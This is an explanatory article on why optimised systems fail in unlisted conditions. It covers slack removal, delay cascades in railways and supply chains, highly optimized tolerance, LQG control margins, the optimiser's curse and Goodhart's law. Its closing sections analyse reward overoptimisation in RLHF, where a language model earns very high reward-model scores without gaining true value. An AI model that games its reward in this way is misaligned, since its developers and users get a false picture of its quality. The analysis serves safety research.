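# Optimisation as a source of catastrophic failure: why optimising systems behave badly in unusual conditions and when they interact

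## What optimising a system means, and the argument that it invites disaster

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on a stated measure. Airlines optimise crew rosters, structural engineers optimise the weight of a bridge, and AI developers optimise the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network. This usually works, in the sense that the chosen design scores better on the measure than the alternatives considered.

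An argument that recurs in engineering, economics and AI safety holds that optimisation helps a system perform well in the conditions its designers expected but leaves it vulnerable to severe failure in others. Other optimised systems often create these unexpected conditions.

### From an objective to a design

Course notes from the University of Illinois define the minimiser of a function *f* over a set *S* as the point *x*\* for which *f*(*x*\*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*. In engineering, *S* is the set of possible designs and *f* gives each design a score, where lower is better. The quantity that the search makes as small, or as large, as it can is called the **objective**.

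A bridge or a timetable has no single score, though. It has one score in calm weather and another in a storm, so the designer must also write down which circumstances to expect and how often. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) puts this formally as a "task context", a set of tasks together with a probability distribution over them, and defines the best system as the one that scores highest in that context. A simple version of the same idea gives each design *x* the value

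V(*x*) = Σ q(*c*) · s(*x*, *c*)

where *c* runs over the listed conditions, q(*c*) is the assumed frequency of each, and s(*x*, *c*) is the design's score when that condition holds. The list and its frequencies make up the **anticipated conditions**. **Unusual conditions** are those that the designers left off the list or weighted far too lightly. Designers can seldom search every possibility, and how hard they push (how many designs they compare, say, or how far they move from an ordinary starting point) is the **optimisation pressure**.

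Two judgements come before any of this arithmetic. The first is the choice of objective, which according to *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) is to some extent arbitrary, so that results can vary widely with it. A railway that wants to serve its passengers well may count passengers carried, because that is something it can measure. The count is a **proxy objective**, a measurable stand-in that agrees only in part with what the railway wants. The second judgement is that the design that comes out best on paper is the right one to build. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) points to the assumptions that decision-makers make here, including one about how this decision relates to others. That assumption is easy to miss in the formula above, where the frequencies q(*c*) do not depend on *x*, which amounts to assuming that nobody else will react to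 the new design.

### Optimised systems and systems that optimise

The word **optimiser** covers both a process that searches for a good design and a system that searches while it runs. Engineers finish searching for a good bridge design before the first car crosses, and planners finish arranging a timetable before it is printed. The bridge and the timetable do no searching of their own. A trading program, however, compares possible orders while the market is open and places the one with the highest expected profit. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, also searches as it runs.

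Many AI systems are both products of optimisation and optimisers themselves. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) observes that "gradient optimizers", procedures that repeatedly adjust numbers in whatever direction reduces the error, set the internal numbers of a machine-learning system. The finished system may itself act like an agent, with open-ended tasks in a complicated environment. A railway company that redraws its timetable every year is a slower example, since each timetable is fixed but the company keeps searching for a better one.

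Proponents predict that an optimised bridge will have a weakness that shows only in conditions the engineers did not list. They predict the same of a trading program, and also that its own reactions will help produce such conditions, for itself and for every other program in the market.

### The argument in steps

1. A design's score depends only on the objective and the anticipated conditions. Nothing else affects which design wins.
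2. Slack, spare parts and reserve staff cost something and often add nothing to that score. A thorough search therefore removes them.
3. Sooner or later, unusual conditions arrive in which those reserves would have mattered.
4. Each system's surroundings contain other optimisers. They have shed reserves too, and they react to one another, so they help to create unusual conditions and to spread them.
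5. Rare losses can therefore be very large compared with the ordinary gains.

The first step is true almost by definition, because a condition with an assumed frequency of zero adds nothing to V(*x*), whatever happens to the design when that condition occurs. The removal of slack is almost as certain if a spare part costs money and raises the score in no listed condition, because the design without it then scores higher.

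But the premise describes a particular objective, and designers can choose another. *Redundancy Optimization of Finite-Dimensional Structures* (2016) maximises a structure's worst-case performance when nobody knows beforehand which components will be deficient. That objective rewards spare members. Whether real designers leave reserves unrewarded is therefore an empirical question. The rest of the argument is also empirical, since it depends on how often unusual conditions occur, how many of them other optimisers cause, and how large the losses are.

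### An invented example: ten deliveries

Suppose a van makes ten deliveries a day, and its timetable allows five spare minutes at each stop. The planner's objective is to make the round as short as possible, and the available records cover only ordinary days, when the driver spends the spare minutes sitting in the van. On every recorded day, the spare minutes lengthen the round and bring no benefit. The planner therefore cuts them all, and on an ordinary day the round ends 50 minutes earlier with every parcel on time.

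Then roadworks hold the van up for 15 minutes before the first delivery.

| Stop | Minutes late, old timetable | Minutes late, new timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 15 at each stop |
| Total | 30 | 150 |

The old timetable absorbs the delay within three stops. Under the new one it reaches every later customer.

The planner may still have been right. Even on the bad day the van gets home 35 minutes earlier than it would have under the old timetable, and the harm falls entirely on people who had relied on the promised times. If a minute of a customer's time counts the same as a minute of the driver's, cutting the slack gains 50 minutes on a good day and loses 85 on a bad one (120 extra minutes of lateness, less the 35 saved). The cut is worthwhile if fewer than about 37% of days are bad, so a planner who expects roadworks one day in ten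 should make it.

Suppose the tenth stop is now a ferry that sails ten minutes after the van is due, and that missing it means losing a cargo valued at 2,000 minutes. The cut is then worthwhile only if bad days are rarer than about one in 43. Three months of records might contain one such day or none, so the planner can barely estimate the frequency on which the decision depends. The new timetable also has **fragility**, which means that a small or unlisted change in conditions can cause a large rise in loss. The van catches the ferry if it is nine minutes late and misses it if it is eleven. In this argument, a **catastrophe** is a loss that is far larger than the system's ordinary gains and hard to reverse. Ten late parcels are not a catastrophe, but the loss of the cargo begins to be one, at least for its owner.

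### What happens when tasks wait for one another

Planners of real timetables face the same choice. *Phase Synchronization in Railway Timetables* (2010), which deals with German long-distance trains, describes it in terms of the time between connecting trains. Keeping this time short is efficient, but extra minutes make the timetable more robust by providing a buffer against late arrivals. Delays also spread through crews. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, describe trains that cannot leave because their crew is still on a late arrival, and operators who consider saving money on reserve crews after a run of good service. They also reproduce a record of the Dutch railways on 3 February 2012. Winter weather the night before had left scattered delays by early morning, and these worsened all day until the operators lost their overview of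 the network and a significant part of it shut down. Because a train that waits for its crew is following the rules, this kind of spread is an **interaction failure**, in which several systems together produce harm while each does what it was built to do.

How much slack would be enough? Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, worked this out for a simplified network. Each task waits for *K* earlier tasks. Its delay is the worst of their delays, minus a time buffer *B* (or zero, if the buffer covers it all), plus a fresh random delay of its own. With no buffer at all, every delay passes on whole. For one common type of random delay they derived a critical buffer B_c from the equation

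B_c · exp(1 − B_c) = 1/*K*

with the average fresh delay as the unit of time. Above B_c delays die out. Below it the average delay grows by B_c − *B* at every step, without limit.

For a chain in which each task waits for one other, like the van's round, the formula gives a critical buffer of 1, meaning the slack need only exceed the average fresh delay. If each task waits for two others, the critical buffer is about 2.7, and for ten others about 4.9. A buffer of two average delays is therefore more than enough for a single van but too small for a network in which every task waits for two others. A planner who tests routes one at a time will underestimate the buffer the network needs, and the test results won't reveal the error. The required buffer grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of *K*, so protecting a dense network need not take an enormous amount of slack.

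Some evidence suggests that real railways behave like this. *Complex delay dynamics on railway networks* builds a model of delays from railway data. The 2017 model no longer generated large disruptions when delays could not pass between trains, so bad weather alone does not appear to cause a network-wide breakdown.

### Do operators really move towards the edge?

The buffer in the delay model is a fixed number that the modellers set by hand. The model shows the buffer size at which delays suddenly worsen, but it does not show that operators cut their buffers towards that size, which the argument also requires.

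In their essay on critical fragility, Moran and colleagues argue that long stability makes safeguards look like needless hindrances, so operators dismantle them. The economist Hyman Minsky made the same argument about finance, where regulators impose limits after a crash and relax them as the memory fades. Competition makes the problem worse. A firm that alone keeps large stocks pays for storage that its rivals do without, so the whole industry can settle into an **equilibrium** with thin reserves, in which no firm can do better by changing course alone. The firms then tend to run short together, a **correlated failure** in which errors add up instead of cancelling. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) argues that short-sighted local cost-cutting can push a whole system to the critical point without anyone intending or noticing it.

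This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, found a boundary in simulated supply chains beyond which collapse in finite time is almost certain. Their model leaves out the cost of holding stocks, so the claim that firms drift towards the boundary is an inference about their behaviour, not a result of the simulation. They also found that the fragile region can disappear if firms are able to switch suppliers quickly. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who worked on several of these models, argues in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) that optimisation tends to use up the redundancy that would protect a system, but he calls the models toys and says there is as yet "no smoking gun".

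He also explains why losses near the edge could be so large. Suppose each failure triggers on average R₀ further failures. At R₀ = 1, the probability of a cascade of size *S* falls off as *S* to the power −3/2, so a cascade a hundred times larger is only about a thousand times rarer. Such a quantity is **heavy-tailed**, meaning that its extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. By the same formula, cascades much larger than a hundred failures become much rarer at R₀ = 0.9, so a modest reduction in R₀ removes most of the worst cases.

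Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers of AI systems have some incentive to make them robust to familiar problems, but little to prepare them for events unlike anything in the past. They give the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of optimisers creating such an event. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and to one another's effects, and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes.

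### Four views and three disputes

People who accept this outline still disagree about where the danger lies. Some think it comes from the tuning itself, because a design fitted closely to expected conditions becomes weak in others, even when its objective is exactly right. Others blame the objective, since a proxy that works under light optimisation pressure can stop matching its purpose when the search pushes hard. A third group thinks the harm comes from interaction, so inspecting any single system won't reveal it. Others disagree with all three and think better engineering can remove the danger, by including rare conditions and reserves in the objective and testing for them. The worst-case structures and the quick-switching supply chains both support this last view.

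These camps disagree on three factual questions. The first is whether trained systems, especially AI, break down in unusual conditions or keep working because their broad training carries over. The second is whether making the parts of a system more capable makes the whole safer or causes the parts to disrupt one another in new ways. The third is whether the damage is usually recoverable or permanent when optimisers interact badly.

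## The view that tuning for expected conditions creates weakness elsewhere

Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, make the fullest case that tuning is dangerous in itself, even when the objective is right and no other systems interfere. In *Highly optimized tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle (1999) argued that engineering and natural selection both produce systems that perform very well under familiar uncertainties but are hypersensitive to design flaws and to disturbances nobody planned for. They called this state highly optimized tolerance, and often describe such systems as "robust, yet fragile".

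A short letter also titled *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives computer networks as an example. A network can lose a router or a line with little harm, yet a bug in its software can do great damage. Protective relays carry electric grids through most disturbances, but a small local fault occasionally grows into a failure that costs billions of dollars.

### The forest model

The letter's main model is a forest on a square grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or is empty. One spark falls on the grid, and the forester knows how likely it is to land on each site. It is quite likely to land near one corner and very unlikely to land far from it. A spark that lands on a tree burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through a chain of neighbours, while one that lands on an empty site does nothing. The forester tries to maximise the yield, which is the average density of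 trees still standing after the spark.

When a forester plants at random on a large grid, extra trees raise the yield until they fill about 59% of the grid. Near this critical density, neighbouring trees join into a single cluster that spans the whole forest, so one spark can destroy most of it. Above that density, planting more trees lowers the yield, and a nearly full random forest burns almost completely.

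A forester who chooses where to plant can do much better. The best layouts fill most of the grid and leave lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Each firebreak takes up space where trees could grow, so the forester puts many of them where sparks are likely and few where sparks are rare. A fairly simple search can find good layouts. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always at the site that raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9, far higher than a random forest can reach. The average fire was also smaller than in a random forest at its critical density, although the designed forest held more trees to burn.

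Fire sizes varied enormously, however. Most sparks fell among the dense firebreaks and burned a small patch, but the few that fell where sparks were rare burned a very large one. Fire sizes therefore had a heavy tail, even though the spark pattern followed a thin-tailed bell curve.

The designed forest has two weaknesses that the random one lacks. If a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads through it into the next patch, whereas one more tree barely affects a random forest. The designed forest also depends on the spark pattern. If the forester has tuned the layout to a bell curve and sparks then fall evenly across the grid, the chance that a spark hits a given patch is proportional to the patch's area, and the largest patches are those the forester left without firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle calculated that the frequency of fires then rises in proportion to their size, so the biggest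 fires become the most common. In a random forest, the spark pattern does not affect the distribution of fires.

This shows that fragility can appear in a design with a sensible objective, correct probabilities and no opponent. They did not offer it as a theory of forestry, and they call it "at best remotely connected" to the subject.

### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

The grid makes the general rule hard to see. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, removed the geometry and kept only the division of protection among hazards. Let p_i be the probability that hazard *i* strikes in a given period, r_i the protection spent on it, and l_i the loss if it strikes. The designer has a fixed total of protection *R* and wants to

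minimise Σ p_i · l_i, where l_i = r_i^(−b) and Σ r_i = *R*.

The number *b* measures how well protection works, since doubling r_i divides the loss by 2^b. (Doyle and Carlson's own formula also subtracts a constant, so that full protection brings the loss to zero. The best division is the same either way.)

At the best division, moving a little protection from one hazard to another can't reduce the expected loss. A little more protection against hazard *i* lowers the expected loss at the rate b · p_i · r_i^(−(1+b)), so this rate must be equal for all hazards. Setting it to a common value and solving for r_i gives

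r_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+b)).

Substituting this into the loss formula gives l_i ∝ p_i^(−b/(1+b)), which rearranges to

p_i ∝ l_i^(−(1+1/b)).

The best design therefore allows larger losses from rarer hazards. If there are many hazards, the losses follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a loss falls as a fixed power of its size.

In an invented example, a farmer has one unit of protection to divide between frost, which strikes in any given year with probability 0.9, and flood, which strikes with probability 0.1. If *b* is 1, the rule says protection should be proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, about 0.949 and 0.316, a ratio of three to one. Frost protection therefore gets 0.75 of the unit and flood protection gets 0.25, so a frost causes a loss of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and a flood causes a loss of 1/0.25 = 4.

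| Division of protection (frost / flood) | Expected yearly loss as forecast | Expected yearly loss if the probabilities swap |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned: 0.75 / 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.73 |
| Even: 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Tuning lowers the average loss by 0.4 a year if the forecast holds and raises it by 1.73 a year if the probabilities swap. A farmer who cares only about the average loss should still tune if they think the chance of a swap is less than about 19%.

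Flood makes up a tenth of the expected strikes and gets a quarter of the protection, so the optimum still includes protection against a rare hazard if the farmer has listed it. But a new crop pest that the farmer never considered has an assumed probability of zero, so it gets no protection, and 1/r has no upper limit. In practice the farm loses whatever the pest can reach. Listing a hazard matters far more here than estimating its probability precisely. If the farmer had listed the pest with a probability of just 0.01, the best division would have set aside about 7% of the protection for it, and the expected loss from frost and flood would have risen only from 1.6 to 1.73.

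Doyle and Carlson also warn about hazards the designer has listed. If the designer misjudges their probabilities, protection goes to the wrong places. The error is most serious for the hazards the designer thinks rarest, because they have the least protection. Fitting a design more closely to the assumed probabilities improves its performance when they are right, but may increase its losses when they are wrong.

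*Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) makes the stronger claim that a highly structured interior and robust-yet-fragile behaviour are "inevitably intertwined", rather than paired by an accident of evolution or engineering. The farm example links tuning to fragility only when total protection is fixed. Doubling the protection from one unit to two halves every loss, so the tuned farm loses 1.87 a year after a swap, less than the even split lost with one unit. A richer farmer can therefore be safer against everything on the list. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) gives a reason why extra protection may not end the problem. It argues that engineers and evolution add complexity mainly to make systems robust, and that this complexity can itself create new fragility. That is plausible for software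 and power grids, but the resource formula has no term for complexity, so it does not prove that the link is inevitable.

### What happens when selection looks only at recent events

The forester and the farmer in these models know their probabilities, but real operators often judge a design by its recent performance. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated both cases with a population of up to 1,000 small forests that reproduce, mutate and compete for space. They scored some forests, the "hares", on their yield after the latest spark only, and the others, the "tortoises", on their average yield over all possible sparks. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died.

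The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks seldom fall, because trees there scored better than gaps in almost every generation. For long periods they filled nearly all the available places and held the tortoises down to the 50 places that the simulation reserved for each type. Then a spark landed in that corner, the fire burned most of each hare forest, and the hares collapsed to their own reserved 50. The tortoises spread until the hares outcompeted them again. When Zhou and colleagues removed the reserved places, one type quickly took over. A population of only tortoises lasted indefinitely, while a population of only hares eventually died out.

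Here, unlike in the delay models, competition on recent results removes the safeguards without anyone deciding to cut them. But the modellers built the short memory into the hares, so the simulation can't show how many firms or engineers behave like that. The tortoises are also a problem for the simplest version of the argument, because they too were optimised by selection, on a complete list of sparks, and they survived. The hares died because they were selected on narrow evidence.

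### An optimal controller with almost no margin

In control engineering, it can be proved that tuning a feedback controller to work faster under expected conditions can reduce its tolerance of unexpected ones. A feedback controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and acts to bring it back. A hypothetical ship's autopilot uses a model of the ship to work out how to remove a fraction *k* of the remaining error at each step. If the ship responds to the rudder *m* times as strongly as the model assumes, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *mk*. With *k* = 1 and an accurate model, the error disappears in one step, the fastest possible correction. But if *m* is greater than 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, and the swings grow without limit. With *k* = 0.5, the autopilot works more slowly but remains stable for any *m* below 4.

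This tolerance is a **stability margin**, the amount by which the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes things worse. The gain margin is the tolerance for error in the strength of the response, and the phase margin is the tolerance for extra lag, measured in degrees of a cycle.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a standard method for computing an optimal controller. The designer supplies a linear model of the system, a penalty that adds up squared errors and squared control effort, and a bell-curve description of disturbances and sensor noise. The method returns the controller with the lowest expected penalty. In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström say LQG became popular because engineers could automate the design, the result was "optimal", and space and aircraft projects often had good models.

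An earlier result was also reassuring, because it showed that the same kind of optimisation gives generous margins when a controller can measure the whole state of the system exactly. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's slides, the real response can then be anything from half the modelled strength upwards, and the loop can tolerate a phase shift of 60 degrees. In most real systems, sensors measure only part of the state, and do so with noise, so LQG adds a filter that uses the model to estimate the rest. The abstract of Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) reads "There are none", meaning that the margins are no longer guaranteed once this filter is added.

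Doyle proved it with a counterexample that has just two internal variables, one control input and one noisy measurement. In this system the loop becomes unstable once the real response exceeds the modelled one by a factor of more than

1 + 1/(d · f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here *q* is the penalty on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. With *q* and σ both equal to 1, the formula gives 1.056, so hardware that responds 6% more strongly than the model will destabilise the optimal controller. With both equal to 100, an excess of 0.7% is enough. Larger values make the margin arbitrarily small. Doyle says that control engineers had often treated these adjustments, a smaller penalty on effort and a larger assumed disturbance, as ways to make a design less sensitive.

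The margin can vanish because LQG does not optimise for it. The LQG calculation assigns probabilities to disturbances and sensor noise, but treats the strength of the system's response as a single fixed number. It assumes that errors in that number never occur, like the pest in the farmer example. The filter uses the same number, so when the real response is stronger, its estimates are wrong and the controller acts on them.

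Doyle proved that LQG guarantees no margin, which is a narrower result than people sometimes take from it. Many LQG controllers could still have good margins, and he advised designers to test the margins of each design. Optimal controllers aren't always fragile, since the controller with full measurements is optimal for its own problem and tolerates very large errors in the model. But Doyle's proof does show that optimality doesn't guarantee safety. The problem isn't confined to hard cases, as he notes that similar examples are easy to build from systems that are stable without any controller.

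### Power laws have other causes

Highly optimized tolerance attracted early interest partly because it fitted data. Doyle and Carlson used geometry to predict *b* for forest fires. The firebreaks that divide a forest into patches are lines, while the loss is an area. Halving the width of every patch doubles the length of firebreak per hectare and cuts the burned area to a quarter, so *b* should be 2. The model then predicts that the number of fires of at least a given area falls to a tenth when that area grows a hundredfold. This closely matched data on 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. A similar argument with *b* = 1 fitted the sizes of 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University.

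A good fit of this kind is weak evidence of optimisation. Self-organised criticality is a rival explanation, in which simple local rules bring a system to a critical point without a designer or selection for performance. The standard example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain until avalanches of every size run down it. With *b* = 2, the resource formula gives p ∝ l^(−3/2), the same exponent as in Bouchaud's cascades at the critical point, which have a different cause.

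Other versions of the two theories make different numerical predictions. In the standard self-organised forest model, the count of fires falls only to about half when the area grows a hundredfold, whereas the measured count falls to a tenth. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the optimised forest model and found that the count should fall to a thousandth, which is far below the measured value. They also pointed out that the power law depends on a designer who cares only about the average loss, because one who especially wanted to avoid large losses would choose a layout with a shorter tail.

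Manning, Carlson and Doyle later explained the discrepancy in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. The steep fall that Newman and colleagues found occurs in forests with densely packed firebreaks, while the gentler one occurs when firebreaks are sparse. Wildfires, web files and power outages all match the sparse case. The explanation is reasonable, though a theory that allows two exponents is easier to fit than a theory with one.

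Doyle and Carlson acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that records of fires from times without human intervention have much the same exponent as modern ones. They suggest that a fire front stops wherever something absorbs its energy, and that rivers or bare rock can do this as well as a firebreak. If so, the geometry of barriers explains the pattern, and the forester's optimisation contributes little to it.

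A more useful difference between the two theories is where they place the start of large events. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review of the field, treats the explanation of large events as the main difference between them. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), which extends the forest model to many self-interested owners, says that a self-organised forest looks much the same everywhere, whereas an optimised one has its firebreaks concentrated in particular areas. Someone who knows the spark pattern assumed for an optimised forest could therefore identify where a disastrous fire would start, but a map of past sparks would not help in a self-organised forest. Carlson and Doyle's letter ranks the power law as the least important of the four features of highly optimized tolerance, behind high yield, hypersensitivity to the unplanned, and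 specialised structure.

### Fragile designs that nobody optimised

Hypersensitivity isn't proof of optimisation either, because a poor design can be fragile too. The random forest planted above its critical density loses most of its trees to a single spark, though nobody tuned it. Similarly, a careless farmer might guess and put 0.25 of the protection into frost and 0.75 into flood. That farm's expected loss is 3.73 a year from the start, the same as the tuned farm's after a swap, so someone who sees only the bad year can't tell the two farms apart.

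The same doubt applies to evidence from biology, because a network can have a few very sensitive parts without being optimal for anything. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) varied the parameters of three cell-cycle models to see which parts were most sensitive, and found that the fragile mechanisms include targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. This fits the theory well, since evolution has had a long time to tune cell division.

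Showing that tuning caused a failure requires comparing the tuned design with a less tuned one, in both expected and unusual conditions. Carlson and Doyle suggest a similar test, which is to rearrange a system slightly, or replace its carefully chosen parts with random ones, and see whether its behaviour changes radically. They give the example of water in a pipe. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure that rises with the speed of the flow) of about 100,000, while in a rough, twisting pipe it becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe therefore carries much more water for the same pressure, but slight vibration or roughness can disrupt its flow.

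The pipe and the farm are both highly tuned and sensitive, but they fail differently. When flow in the smooth pipe turns turbulent, the pipe loses its advantage, but there is no obvious reason why it should carry less water than the rough pipe would have. The tuned farm does much worse in a flood than the farm with the even split, because the farmer got the extra frost protection by reducing flood protection. Smoothing the pipe involved no such trade-off. The argument that tuning leads to catastrophe depends on cases like the farm, where the gain in ordinary years came from weakening a safeguard.

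## The view that the danger is hard pursuit of an imperfect objective

The forester and the farmer knew exactly what they wanted, and their designs did badly only when sparks or floods came in patterns they had not expected. Other researchers worry more about the objective itself. If a system's score only approximates what its designers want, a thorough search can do harm even in ordinary conditions, because the highest-scoring options may be the ones where the approximation is worst.

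The railway that counts its passengers could go wrong in this way. At first, the cheapest way to raise the count may be to run extra trains, which passengers like. Once extra trains no longer raise it, the cheapest way may be to remove seats so that more people can stand. The railway uses the same measure throughout, but the later gains make passengers worse off.

### The optimiser's curse

A search can mislead people even when its scores are right on average. Suppose a company has ten possible projects, all worth zero, and its analysts' estimates of their value have random, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, it will expect a gain of about 1.54 on average and get nothing. The highest estimate averages 2.51 with 100 worthless projects and 3.24 with 1,000.

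Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best then often is the best, but it shrinks slowly as the differences grow. For three options whose true values are one unit apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 printed in the original paper. The company would pick the best of the three 73% of the time.

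They recommend using Bayesian methods to move each estimate towards the value an analyst would have expected before making it. If the true values of projects also follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, the right correction is to halve every estimate.

| Projects compared | Winning estimate if all are worth 0 | Winning estimate if true values vary | True value of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
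| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Halving every estimate doesn't change their order, so the company picks the same project and expects less from it. But the correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A project with an estimate of 3 and an error spread of 2 is worth about 0.6 on average, while one with an estimate of 1.5 and an error spread of 1 is worth about 0.75.

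The curse is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but it doesn't explain catastrophes, because the true value of the winner keeps rising as the company searches harder, as the last column of the table shows. A harder search can make things worse only if the errors have some further property.

### Goodhart's law and the tail of the error

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, but its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalise this by treating the proxy score as the true value plus an error. They model optimisation pressure as keeping only the options that score above a threshold, and raising that threshold.

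An option can get a very high score because it is very good or because the error in its score is very large. If the error is light-tailed, as with a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that the top options usually have both a good true value and an error in their favour. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a very high score is most likely due to an enormous error, so it carries almost no information about the true value.

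Suppose a firm hires whichever applicant scores highest on a test. Ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test measures it perfectly for everyone except the one applicant in 1,000 who cheats. Cheats have average ability, but cheating adds so many marks that they all outscore every honest applicant. The number of marks added also varies so much that the cheat who gains the most comes first.

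| Applicants | Chance that nobody cheats | Average ability of the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

The test works well with 100 applicants, and a firm that tried it at that scale would usually find no fault in it. But with 10,000 applicants, using the test would be no better than picking someone at random.

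Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as the pressure grows:

- **No Goodhart effect:** the score stays informative and the true value climbs to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the score becomes less and less useful for telling the top options apart, but the true value still climbs to its maximum.
- **Weak:** the true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
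- **Strong:** the true value falls to its minimum.

The company with 1,000 projects is an example of the benign case. The hiring firm is an example of the weak case, because it ends up with average staff rather than the worst available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which optimising the measure further harms the goal, so their definition would include the firm's fall from 2.27 to zero.

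The distribution of a proxy's error can matter far more than how closely the proxy tracks the true value in ordinary use. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.99. If both the true value and the error follow bell curves, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximate formula implies that the proxy stays informative until the search keeps only about one option in 50 billion. If the error follows a power law, their rule of thumb is to be no more selective than keeping the top 14%.

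These results assume that an option's error has nothing to do with its true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. For bell curves they found that the average true value of the options above a high bar *m* is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

where *a* is the variance of the true value, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance, which is negative when large errors tend to go with low value. They proved this for cases where the true value varies more than the error, and there the fraction is always positive, so pressure still helps. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, which breaks that condition, the same fraction is −0.25, so every extra point of score comes with a loss of a quarter of a point of true value. Headlines might work like this if exaggeration gains more clicks than the lost accuracy costs. Light tails are therefore no guarantee of safety.

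They also studied a heavy-tailed case in which options of low value have most of the large errors. The true value then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, which is the reverse of the pattern when errors are independent of value. To predict the effect of a harder search, a designer needs to know which options have the large errors as well as how large those errors get.

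### Penalties for straying from a base model

AI developers know that their proxies are imperfect, and a common precaution is to stop a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers begin with a base language model and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn high predicted scores, minus a penalty for change. In symbols, they maximise

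E[U] − β · D, where D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here *U* is the reward model's score, Q(*x*) is the probability that the base model gives answer *x*, P(*x*) is the probability that the adjusted model gives it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*, is zero if the two models behave identically and grows when the adjusted model makes the base model's rare answers common. Developers hope that the reward model is accurate enough for answers like those of the base model.

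Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope can fail if the base model's scores have a heavy tail. Their proof picks a very high score *t* and raises the probability of answers that score above *t* to c/t. The average score then rises by roughly *c* or more, since a gain of at least *t* arrives with probability c/t. If the base model produces such answers with probability *q*, the penalty is about

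(c/t) · ln((c/t)/q).

With *c* set to 10, the result depends on how fast *q* shrinks as *t* grows. If *q* is 1/*t*³, a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.16 at *t* = 1,000 and about 0.0025 at *t* = 100,000, so the same gain in score requires very little divergence when *t* is large. If *q* is e^(−*t*), a light tail, the divergence is about 10 at both values of *t*.

At t = 100,000, the heavy-tailed model gives its old answers 99.99% of the time. The other 0.01% are answers that the reward model scores far too highly. They raise the average score by at least 10, but users get nothing better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning very high reward with no more true value than the base model offers. The outcome is milder than the name suggests, because the developers have mainly wasted their effort.

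The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true value might rise too. They also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

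### Can developers tell where the proxy will break?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI should expect the strong case. A trained model never fully satisfies even a perfect objective, because a network of limited size can't represent every function, it learns from a finite sample of the world, and its training stops before it reaches the best possible settings. The objective is also imperfect, because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula.

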